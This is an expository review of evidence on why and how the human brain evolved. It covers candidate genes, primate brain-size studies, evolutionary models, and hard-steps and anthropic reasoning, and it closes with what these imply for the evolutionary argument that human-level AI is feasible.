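The gene TKTL1 is one of the most prominent candidates for a human-specific brain change. Its modern version differs by a single amino acid from the archaic version found in Neanderthals. Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version produced many more basal progenitors and neurons in organoids and animals, and suggested that it had helped to expand the frontal lobe. Molz and colleagues tested this by finding 62 living people with the archaic version. Five unrelated carriers had had brain scans, and their frontal lobe measurements mostly fell within the middle half of the normal range. Of nine men who had only the archaic version, four had degrees.

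This is good evidence against a large effect in adults, but an average from five brains has a margin of error of nearly 0.9 standard deviations (1.96/√5), so a modest reduction could go unnoticed. A degree is also a crude measure of cognition, and people who volunteer for such studies aren't typical of the population. Even so, living carriers are better evidence about human brains than organoids are, and the claim that TKTL1 was central to modern intelligence now looks doubtful.

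Another candidate, NOVA1, helps neurons process the RNA copies of their genes. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), Tajima, Vargas and colleagues gave mice the modern human version. The mice had normal-sized brains, but the calls of both pups and adults changed. Molz and colleagues consider the link to human speech speculative, because nobody has tested the speech of people with the archaic version. Organoid studies of NOVA1 have also given conflicting results.

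The modern form of a third gene, ADSL, makes an enzyme less stable. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, found that female mice with the human-like version reached water sooner when it was scarce. Early in each session, they visited the water 1.8 to 2.8 times as often as other females. Males showed no difference. The genetic change may have spread through natural selection, but it is hard to see it as a gain in intelligence. It raises the level of a chemical in the brain, and genetic variants linked to higher levels of that chemical in people are weakly associated with lower intelligence scores.

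The history of FOXP2, an earlier candidate, is one reason to be cautious about these. Families with mutations in this gene have severe speech problems, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee one by two amino acids. Many people concluded that these two changes had recently made language possible. Geneticists later found the same changes in Neanderthals and Denisovans, and found no sign of recent selection in a broader sample of human genomes. FOXP2 still matters for speech, but a mutation can disrupt an ability even if the gene didn't create that ability.

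### Dating variants linked to intelligence

Libedinsky and colleagues instead estimated when variants that affect living people first appeared. Everyone who carries a variant inherited it from a common ancestor, along with the DNA around it. Over generations, the stretch they share gets shorter and collects new mutations, so its length and mutations both indicate the variant's age.

The team dated 33,621 variants that earlier studies had linked to human traits. For each trait, they compared the median age of its variants with the median ages of 10,000 random sets, each containing the same number of similarly common variants. Matching for frequency matters because common variants tend to be older.

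| Trait | Median age of variants (years) | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic traits | 786,000 | older |
| Fluid intelligence | about 500,000 | younger |
| Psychiatric disorders | 476,000 | younger |
| Area of the cortex | 290,000 | younger |
| Depression | about 24,000 | younger |

The method relies on variants that some people have and others lack, so it can't detect changes that everyone shares, including those that separate all people from apes. Its results are therefore evidence about why people differ from one another rather than a record of how human intelligence emerged. About 90% of the data on traits also comes from people of European descent.

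Young variants also don't prove that selection favoured intelligence. Natural selection removes most harmful variants before they get old, so the slightly harmful ones that remain tend to be young too. Consistent with this, Libedinsky and colleagues found younger variants in genes that tolerate little damage. They suggest that selection may have helped some cognitive and psychiatric variants to spread, but acknowledge that matching dates can't establish the cause.

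### From tissue to thought

Together, the experiments make it likely that many separate changes increased the number of neurons or slowed their development. No experiment has shown that any of these changes, alone or in combination, produces human-level cognition. The mice that learned better still had abilities well within the range for mice, and organoids have no senses or behaviour to test.

Lancaster recommends editing an ape cell's own DNA to match the human version, since adding extra copies of a gene doesn't reproduce what happened in evolution. This would give better evidence about the effects on tissue, but testing the effects on thought would require raising an ape with the edited genes, which would be very hard to justify ethically. Molz and colleagues suggest studying the combined effects of many variants in people, but there is nobody to use as a comparison for changes that everyone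 shares.

The genetic evidence can't settle whether humans evolved a larger general capacity or special skills for learning from others, because more neurons and a longer period of learning could support either.

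## Statistical and mathematical tests of why human brains grew

Genetic experiments can show how a larger brain develops, but not why larger brains spread through a population. Their spread is puzzling because brains use so much energy. An adult's brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, about 12 times as much per gram as the rest of the body. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) gives the brain's share of resting energy as about 52% in infants and 66% at its peak in childhood. According to *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), this demand may be why human bodies grow so slowly, which leaves children small and vulnerable for years. A larger brain could spread only if it led to more surviving offspring than using the same energy for muscle, fat or pregnancy would have.

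The main explanations make different predictions. If large brains evolved because they helped primates manage relationships, species with complicated societies should have larger brains for their body size. If they evolved because they helped primates find food, diet should predict brain size better than social complexity does. A third group of explanations is about how our ancestors met the brain's energy needs, and these could be true alongside either of the others.

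### Group size and Dunbar's number

The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains to keep track of allies, rivals and everyone's dealings with everyone else. Its best-known supporter, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, compared 38 genera of primates in 1992. For each he took the average group size and the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The line that fitted best was:

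log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

The human ratio is about 4.1, which predicts a group of 148 people. That figure, rounded to 150, became "Dunbar's number", the supposed limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The slope is so steep that a ratio 10% higher would raise the prediction by 38%.

Supporters point to real human groups of about that size. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* gives average sizes for networks such as Christmas card lists, wedding guests and Facebook friends, with an overall mean of 154. But people belong to groups of many sizes, from households to nations, so it is easy to find some that match.

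Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, using newer data and two methods that allow for shared ancestry. Related species often resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so a dozen macaque species can't be counted as independent data points. The table gives the predicted human group size, with the 95% interval in brackets.

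| Predictor | Bayesian method | Least-squares method |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex volume, allowing for the rest of the brain | 69 (4 to 292) | 16 (2 to 128) |
| Neocortex ratio | 109 (5 to 520) | 42 (5 to 336) |
| Brain weight, allowing for body weight | 80 (4 to 330) | 24 (3 to 176) |

The reanalysis shows that nobody can derive a useful number from primate brains, but it doesn't prove 150 wrong, because all but one of these intervals include it. Lindenfors and colleagues also point out that a line fitted to average group sizes predicts an average, not an upper limit. The social brain hypothesis could still be true without Dunbar's number, because a real trend across many species can give a very poor prediction for one of them.

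### Diet or social life?

A larger comparison gave stronger evidence against the hypothesis itself. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used data on more than 140 primate species. Earlier studies had used up to 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*. After allowing for body size and ancestry, DeCasien and her colleagues found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. Group size, social system and mating system did not explain the differences in brain size.

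DeCasien recounts in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that she started the project after noticing that two studies contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates. Researchers presented both findings as support for the social brain hypothesis, but if either result would have counted as support, neither study was a strong test of the hypothesis.

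The link between eating fruit and having a larger brain has two possible explanations. Fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin, so a better memory and more flexible behaviour may help animals find and open it. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves do, and the extra energy could fuel a larger brain.

Grabowski and colleagues doubted a different part of the method. Most such studies assume that species adapt to a new way of life instantly, although a monkey whose ancestors recently switched to leaves may still have a fruit-eater's brain. They modelled the delay like this, with sizes on a logarithmic scale:

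change in brain size = α × (best size − current size) + effect of body growth + random change

Here α is the speed of adaptation, and the best size depends on diet and social life. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation that body size had left unexplained. Leaf-eating was associated with smaller brains, and more complex social systems were generally associated with larger ones. But the estimates are imprecise. Among species where both sexes have several mates, switching to a leaf diet reduced the predicted brain size by almost half over 73 million years, with a standard error nearly as large as the effect. Group size, the measure behind Dunbar's number, had a slight negative effect.

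Other comparisons also gave mixed results. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found consistent links between brain size and diet in primates, and some support for social explanations. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging*, the distance a species travels each day predicted the size of the whole brain better than population density did, but both predicted the size of the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, about equally well. Different parts of the brain may therefore have grown for different reasons. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found that ways of foraging helped predict brain size, but the effects of social bonds and territories did not fit the social brain hypothesis.

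Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of variables. In *Whatever you want*, Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019) changed which other variables they included in an analysis. The p-value for the number of males in a group, meaning the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if none existed, ranged from 0.039, which researchers usually count as significant, to 0.78. A published link between fruit and brain size lost its significance when they added more species. Venditti and colleagues found that the relationship between brain and body weight is curved, so large leaf-eaters such as gorillas may look small-brained partly because earlier studies compared them with a straight line.

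### How to pay for a larger brain

The gut, like the brain, uses a lot of energy, and the human gut is small for our body size. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler argued that meat and other rich foods let our ancestors manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain without raising the body's total needs. They called this the expensive-tissue hypothesis.

The expensive tissue hypothesis predicts that animals with larger brains should have smaller guts. In 2011 Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 mammal species and found no such pattern after accounting for body fat. But when Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, the fish with larger brains had smaller guts and fewer young. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*,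 use the same trade-off to help explain why some rodents have smaller brains at high altitude. The trade-off therefore seems to exist in some animals but not to be a general rule for mammals.

Humans may not have needed it, because they also have a larger energy budget. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that people use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees and bonobos, after adjusting for body size. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 410 kilocalories a day.

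Cooking could have helped to supply that energy. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* (Mualem, Morales-Quezada and colleagues, 2024) notes that cooked food is easier to digest and yields more calories, whereas a gorilla, which eats its food raw, has to eat for about eight hours a day. Experiments by Rachel Carmody and colleagues support this part of the argument. They found in 2011 that mice kept more weight when fed cooked meat or sweet potato than when fed the same food raw.

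The timing of cooking is a bigger problem. Mualem and colleagues date the first use of fire to about 1.5 million years ago, half a million years after brains in *Homo* began to grow. Signs of regular hearths become common only after about 400,000 years ago. Open fires rarely leave traces, so earlier cooking is possible, but on present evidence cooking fits the later growth of the brain better than its start. Cooking also explains only how people could get enough energy for a large brain, not why the extra calories went to the brain instead of to having more children.

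### A model of growth and energy

McElreath compares these statistical studies to trying to understand racing cars by relating engine size to weight and shape. An engineer would instead use physics to calculate which combination of parts makes the fastest car. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried something similar for the brain. Their model works as follows:

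1. Each individual is a female whose body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else.
2. Her energy budget at each age depends on her body weight and her success at getting food. She first pays to maintain the tissue she already has.
3. Her genes control how she divides the remaining energy between growing the three kinds of tissue.
4. Part of the brain's energy pays for learning and remembering skills.
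5. She uses these skills in four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and with a partner against another pair.
6. Success brings in energy for more growth and eventually for offspring. The computer looks for a growth plan that no rare mutant could improve on.

Apart from some food from her mother when she is young, her success depends on a simple fraction:

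chance of success = competence / (competence + difficulty)

If a female's competence equals the difficulty of a task, she succeeds half the time. Doubling her competence raises that to 67% when she is digging up roots, because the roots don't get any harder to dig up. If she is competing against a rival whose competence also doubles, her chance stays at 50%, and both now have brains that need more energy. Arms races in the model therefore fail to produce stable human-sized brains. Competition leaves too little energy for the body, and in some runs the females stop putting energy into brain growth and reproduce early instead.

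González-Forero and Gardner tried different mixes of the four challenges and compared the model's adults with an average woman. The best match was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. The model also gave roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood.

The 60% is the share of challenges in which a female faces nature alone, not the share of brain growth due to ecology. Ecology accounts for the growth in this model, since ecological challenges alone produce brains as large as a Neanderthal's. Social life reduces the growth. Adding cooperation shrinks the brains, because a female can rely on her partner's skills and use less energy on her own.

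A close match is weak evidence because the model had three adjustable proportions (the fourth follows from them) and had to match only two numbers, adult brain and body weight. The ages of the life stages would be a better test, but González-Forero and Gardner had already chosen nine other settings to reproduce human growth under purely ecological challenges, which may have tilted the result towards ecology. The model's social challenges are also narrow. Females use their social skills only to get energy, not to choose mates, gain status or protect their children, although these uses are central to many versions of the social brain hypothesis.

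### The 2024 revision

The first version calculated only where evolution would end up. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, follows the path there, starting from bodies and brains like those of *Australopithecus*. In the revised model, a female's fertility depends only on her number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed. Brain size therefore changes only through its genetic link with follicles:

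change in brain size ∝ sum over all ages of (genetic link between brain size and follicles at that age × selection for follicles at that age)

Brain size and the number of follicles are positively linked when genes that enlarge the brain also increase the number of follicles later in life. In the human scenario, this link is strong enough for adult brain size to evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. González-Forero concludes that the brain expanded as a by-product of selection for fertility.

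This is less surprising than it sounds, because in the model brains help females learn skills, skills bring in food, and food supplies the energy to grow follicles. Many biologists would describe this as selection for larger brains. The absence of direct selection also follows from the model's assumption that only follicles affect fertility or survival. If clever females were also better at avoiding leopards, selection would act directly on their brains.

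The model fits some fossils better than others. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report a fairly good match for the path to *Homo sapiens*. But in the model, Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and brains in the *Homo habilis* scenario swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before they settle. The model also implies that early hominins got most of their food cooperatively and later ones mostly alone, which is hard to reconcile with what is known about either chimpanzees or people.

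### Culture and runaway growth

The model produces human-sized brains only if individuals keep benefiting from learning. A forager who learns alone soon runs out of useful things to discover, so extra brain tissue helps her less and less. If she can draw on what her whole group knows, she always has something else worth learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture kept the benefits of learning high in humans, but McElreath notes that the model doesn't include any cultural dynamics.

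Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a model that does. Larger brains can store more knowledge, and a larger stock of knowledge makes it worth having a larger brain to learn it. A simplified calculation shows when such a feedback runs away. Suppose that each extra gram of brain adds enough shared knowledge to make another f grams worthwhile. An initial gain of one gram then grows to

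1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

The total is 2 grams when f is 0.5 and 10 grams when f is 0.9. If f reaches 1, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of food or the difficulty of giving birth. Two species that differ only slightly in f could end up with brains of very different sizes.

In the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a takeoff depends on several conditions. Learners must copy accurately, or knowledge disappears as fast as people add to it. If each generation discovers 10 new techniques and passes on half of what it knows, the stock levels off at 20, but if it passes on 99%, the stock reaches 1,000. The ancestors must be fairly good at learning alone, or there is little worth copying. Knowledge must bring in enough extra food to feed the brain, and most offspring must not come from just a few individuals.

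The archaeological record supports a role for culture in the later growth of the brain. Toolmaking became steadily more complicated from about 600,000 years ago, roughly when González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's explanation requires learning to start bringing benefits for longer. But by then brains were already about twice the size of an *Australopithecus* brain. Cumulative culture can't explain that first doubling unless it began much earlier and left little trace in stone tools. Simpler learning from others, such as copying where and how a mother finds food, might have contributed from the start.

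### Why other apes did not follow

One possible answer is that other apes lacked a precondition, which may have been accurate copying. The precondition wasn't the long increase in primate brain size, because all apes shared that. In the peanut-box experiment, chimpanzees learned the technique only after watching it at least nine times, which would make it hard for complicated skills to survive from one generation to the next.

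Another possibility is that great apes could have evolved larger brains but did well enough without them, because the benefits wouldn't have outweighed the extra food and growing time. They already have few young and raise them slowly, and a brain that took longer to grow would slow reproduction further. A gorilla that spends most of the day eating leaves has little time to gather the extra food a larger brain would need.

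Chance may also have played a part. In González-Forero's model, the same conditions that produce a human-sized brain from one ancestor produce no brain at all from another whose body was too small at the start. An accident that changed an ancestor's body size or diet could therefore have affected brain evolution millions of years later.

These explanations can overlap, and we can't choose between them by comparing species. Humans differ from other apes in cooking, language, upright walking, teaching and much else. All of these traits occur together in the one living species whose brain tripled, so each correlates perfectly with the tripling. Adding a hundred more monkey species to the data doesn't help, because none of them cooks or talks. They would help explain why a spider monkey's brain is larger than a howler monkey's, but the cause of that difference may not be what enlarged human brains.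 Brain size could also correlate with group size because species that acquired large brains for some other reason used them to live in larger groups.

Extinct hominins add data but hardly any independent cases, because they inherited much from the same ancestors. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) used fossils from the last million years to test the effects of climate on body and brain size. Such studies can follow changes within the human line, but brains, tools and diets were also changing together there.

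González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose building a detailed model of each explanation and keeping whichever best reproduces the growth of brains and bodies over a lifetime and over millions of years. This would take hundreds of thousands of runs. González-Forero estimates that the work would have taken about 800 years with the 2018 model, which needed three days per run. The 2024 version needs only four minutes per run, so the work could be finished in months. The comparison still requires competing models that are comparably detailed, including one in which social skills do more than bring in food.

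## What one planet's history can show about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Even a complete account of why human brains grew would not tell us how likely that growth was. The existence-proof argument for AI depends on that likelihood, because it assumes that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve must come from a planet where it did evolve, yet people often cite evolution's success on Earth as support for this assumption.

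### The observation selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom use two scenarios to explain the problem. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In "Hard Intelligence", no such path exists, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life reaches that level, by luck. In both scenarios, every civilization that studies its own past finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so people's existence alone can't show which scenario is true.

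This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because observers always find themselves on a world where observers evolved. Someone who estimated the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only winners would have the same problem. The effect could hide how unlikely anything that human existence required was, including the first neurons, the origin of life and the layout of the solar system.

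*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Whitmire's objection to this reasoning. He argues that scientists shouldn't treat life on Earth as certain just because they know it exists, but should ask how probable it would have seemed without that knowledge. By that test, the existence of life on Earth favours theories in which life starts easily.

How much it favours them depends on how one describes the evidence. Easy origins make life on this particular planet more probable, but they hardly affect the probability of life somewhere if there are enough planets. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, calculate what observers can learn from their own existence. If there are N suitable planets, and each has a chance p of producing observers, the probability that at least one does so is

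1 − (1 − p)^N

If intelligence has probability p of evolving on each of a million planets, the probability that it evolves on at least one is close to 1 whenever p is well above one in a million. Our existence is then evidence only against values of p around one in a million or lower. With more planets, p could be even lower without making our existence surprising.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and Carter took the habitable period to be about 10 billion years, the time for which the Sun can burn hydrogen in its core. The two times differ only by a factor of about 2, although one seems to depend on biology and the other on nuclear physics. Mills and colleagues describe how he considered three possibilities for the time that intelligence typically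 takes to evolve:

- **Much less than the Sun's lifetime.** Observers should then usually find themselves on a young planet, and Earth is not young.
- **About the same as the Sun's lifetime.** This would be an unexplained coincidence.
- **Much more than the Sun's lifetime.** Most planets would then never produce observers. The few that did would have to do so before their star made them uninhabitable, and would probably do so fairly late.

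Carter chose the third possibility, which implies that human-like life is very rare. He suggested that evolution had to take one or more hard steps. A hard step is a change that human-like intelligence requires and that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in only a dozen.

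### How the hard-steps model works

Suppose a hard step has a constant chance λ of happening each year once the previous step is complete. Its chance of happening within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.

If there are two steps, the first can happen at any time s before t, which leaves t − s years for the second. Adding up the possibilities for every s gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. Each further step contributes another factor of t, so for n steps:

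chance of finishing by time t ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × t^n / n!

This chance is tiny, but observers exist only on planets that finish before their habitable period T ends. Among those planets, the share that finish by time t is

(t/T)^n

The λs cancel out, so the timing doesn't depend on how hard each step was. The average finishing time is T × n/(n + 1), which leaves an average of T/(n + 1) before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The average gap between one hard step and the next is also T/(n + 1).

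The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a rare successful attempt, the three hardest might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. The times therefore give some idea of how many hard locks there were, but not how hard they were.

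Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to estimate how many rare mutations it takes to turn a healthy cell cancerous, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Cancer researchers can compare the model with data from many patients, whereas Carter had data from only one planet.

### How many hard steps?

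Setting the time Earth has left equal to the average, T/(n + 1), gives a simple estimate:

n = time elapsed / time left

Carter's original estimate of how long Earth will remain habitable now looks much too long. The Sun is getting brighter, which will probably make Earth too hot for life or leave its plants without enough carbon dioxide long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. Mills and colleagues cite estimates that the biosphere will end in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

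| Assumption | Elapsed (billion years) | Left (billion years) | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth habitable for 10 billion years | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Biosphere ends in 1.9 billion years | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Biosphere ends in 1.0 billion years | 4.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

So the estimated number of hard steps, n, rises from about 1 to between 2 and 5. In 2007 Carter gave a range of 4 to 8, and preferred five if life began on Earth or six if it began on Mars.

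One planet's history can't determine the number of hard steps precisely. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. By the same formula, with only one hard step, about 20% would have produced it as late as Earth did. Earth's timing wouldn't be very surprising in either case. Hanson and colleagues estimate 3.9 steps from the time Earth has left, but 12.5 from the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear.

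The timing of intelligence on Earth makes it very unlikely that evolution needed hundreds of hard steps, because intelligence would then have appeared much closer to the end of the planet's habitable period. But timing can't put a limit on how much luck was needed in total. Some requirements may be "try-once" steps, which a planet meets or fails immediately, such as having the right composition when it forms. These steps don't affect when intelligence appears, however improbable they are.

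### Candidate steps and the case for rarity

Carter's first candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" (quoted in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, 2026). Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidates. The origin of life and *Homo sapiens* are on all eight, complex cells on six, oxygen-producing photosynthesis on five, and complex animals on four. Each of these five changes seems to have happened only once, and they are on average 0.84 billion years apart.

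The regular spacing is only weak support for the model, which predicts equal gaps on average but not on any one planet. With five hard steps, the standard deviation of a gap should be about 85% of its average length. For the five candidates it is only about 24% to 48%, so they are more evenly spaced than the model leads us to expect. This may be partly because some researchers made roughly even spacing a criterion for choosing candidates.

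Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of four steps (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how hard the steps were. They first assumed that the average waiting time for each step was equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from about five minutes to 10^19 years. They then used the dates to update this assumption, correcting for the fact that observers arise only on planets where all four steps happened. The table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all four steps in time exceeds each threshold.

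| Planet's chance of success | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is exceptionally rare, and that ours may be the only civilization among the roughly 10^24 stars in the observable universe.

If the model is right, the dates are good evidence against very fast steps. But they can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones, so the conclusion that intelligence is "exceptionally rare" depends heavily on the upper limit the researchers chose for a step's average time, 10^19 years. If the limit were about 4 billion years, there would be a 50% probability that more than one in ten Earth-like planets evolve intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low limit unreasonable when so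 little is known about how the steps happened.

They defend long waiting times with an argument about combinations. If a step needs N independent features at once, each with a 50% chance, the chance of getting them all is 2^(−N), or about one in 10^30 for 100 features. Their own example, protein folding, shows the argument's weakness. A protein that searched at random for its folded shape could take far longer than the age of the universe, but real proteins usually fold in seconds because physical forces guide them. Long waiting times are plausible only if selection had no comparable way to build up the features gradually, and whether it had one is the question at issue.

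### Late because of the environment

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that people appeared late because Earth didn't become suitable for them until late. People can't live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells need much less oxygen, but probably more than the air contained during the first half of that history.

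If human intelligence could only begin to evolve 400 million years ago and the biosphere has a billion years left, the estimated number of hard steps, n, is 400 million divided by a billion. That is 0.4, so no hard step is needed to explain the timing.

Carter had already replied to a similar argument by pointing out that living things made the oxygen, so its rise may have been a hard step or the result of one. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, enough oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They acknowledge that if the rise was unlikely, a version of the hard-steps model would still hold, with geological steps in place of biological ones. Part of Carter's coincidence also remains, because they don't explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up rather than 100 million or 100 billion.

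Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of oxygen with a version of their model in which vertebrates could reach land only after oxygen rose 800 million years ago, and intelligence could evolve only after vertebrates reached land. Fast steps became more likely, but there was still a probability of over 60% that the chance of success was below one in 10^12. This result still assumes that the remaining hundreds of millions of years were spent waiting for rare events, but a long series of easy steps could also have filled them. A hundred steps averaging 3 million years each would take 300 million years, give or take about 30 million.

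### Does happening once mean being unlikely?

Extinction may have hidden other cases of these changes, and of human-like intelligence. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired its photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the much older event that led to green plants. Biologists know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if the amoebas had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody today would recognise them as a second case.

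The first group to make a change may also prevent others from repeating it. Early microbes could have eaten or outcompeted any new form of life, and the oxygen they later released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began. Humans may have had a similar effect by occupying the niche for technological species. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the first intelligent species usually prevents others from evolving, most civilizations will find no others on their own planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

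These possibilities make a step's uniqueness poor evidence that it was improbable, but they don't show that it was probable. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but have not refuted it.

Observations of other planets could help decide between the two. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets. Finding life unrelated to ours would show that the origin of life is not extremely improbable. Red dwarfs, which are small stars, can last about a trillion years. Under the hard-steps model with four steps, 200 times as much time makes success 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times as likely. If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable for life as Earth, it would be very surprising to find ourselves near a star like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that those planets are unsuitable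 for complex life.

### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what observers should infer from the fact that they exist. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them finds that she is in room 7. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. But everyone has a number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, and only 1% of people do if it landed tails. Seeing the 7 therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

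Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before she sees the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Seeing the 7 then favours heads by the same factor, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

Under SSA, human existence doesn't favour either of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, because in both, all evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Under SIA, it favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any evidence biologists are ever likely to find. However, if intelligence evolved very quickly everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, so SIA may favour a moderate level of difficulty.

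Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would reverse their conclusion, but they reject SIA, partly because it makes a huge or infinite universe almost certain before any astronomical evidence is considered. Brewer and colleagues also avoid SIA's preference for universes with many observers. They combine the chance that a particular observer exists with the chance of being that observer among all observers. Under their approach, our late arrival is only weak evidence that intelligence evolves slowly.

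This dispute is unresolved, and fossils can't settle it. But anyone who thinks Earth's history should affect the answer has a reason to use SSA or something similar, since SIA makes most of that history irrelevant.

### Evidence that survives the selection effect

Every trait that observers needed in order to exist must have evolved at least once on their planet, but it need not have evolved twice. Convergent evolution is therefore informative even under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which people didn't need in order to exist. If it initially seems equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of comparable planets, finding it on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

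The intelligence of octopuses and crows similarly suggests that evolving good memory, flexible learning and tool use from a simple nervous system doesn't require extraordinary luck. But these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the first neurons could have been a very lucky accident. Their brains may also work in ways that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, which no known lineage independent of ours has reached.

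The timing of late steps provides separate evidence. Suppose there were five hard steps, the last of which produced human intelligence. The model scatters the other four at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees is about

4 × 6 million / 4.5 billion ≈ 0.5%

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since that split. This is evidence against a long series of lucky accidents in the human line, but it doesn't rule out a single accident, however improbable, perhaps in the origin of language.

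### What follows for AI

If human evolution did need great luck, the implications for AI depend on which steps needed it. The step most relevant to engineers is getting from simple nervous systems to general intelligence, since they don't have to create life, build complex cells or wait for oxygen. The evidence against extreme difficulty, from convergent evolution and late timing, is strongest for that step.

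Even a step that is very rare in nature might not be hard to engineer. No known animal communicates by radio, yet people were sending radio messages within about ten years of first producing radio waves in a laboratory. Unlike natural selection, engineers can plan ahead and start again. In nature, an early type of nervous system might fill every niche and prevent a better one from evolving.

The plan to rerun evolution on computers is more vulnerable than the general argument that engineers can solve whatever evolution solved. If only one planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence, simulating one planet's history would almost certainly fail, however fast the computer. The general argument avoids this problem but needs separate evidence about what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom observe that anyone with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution.

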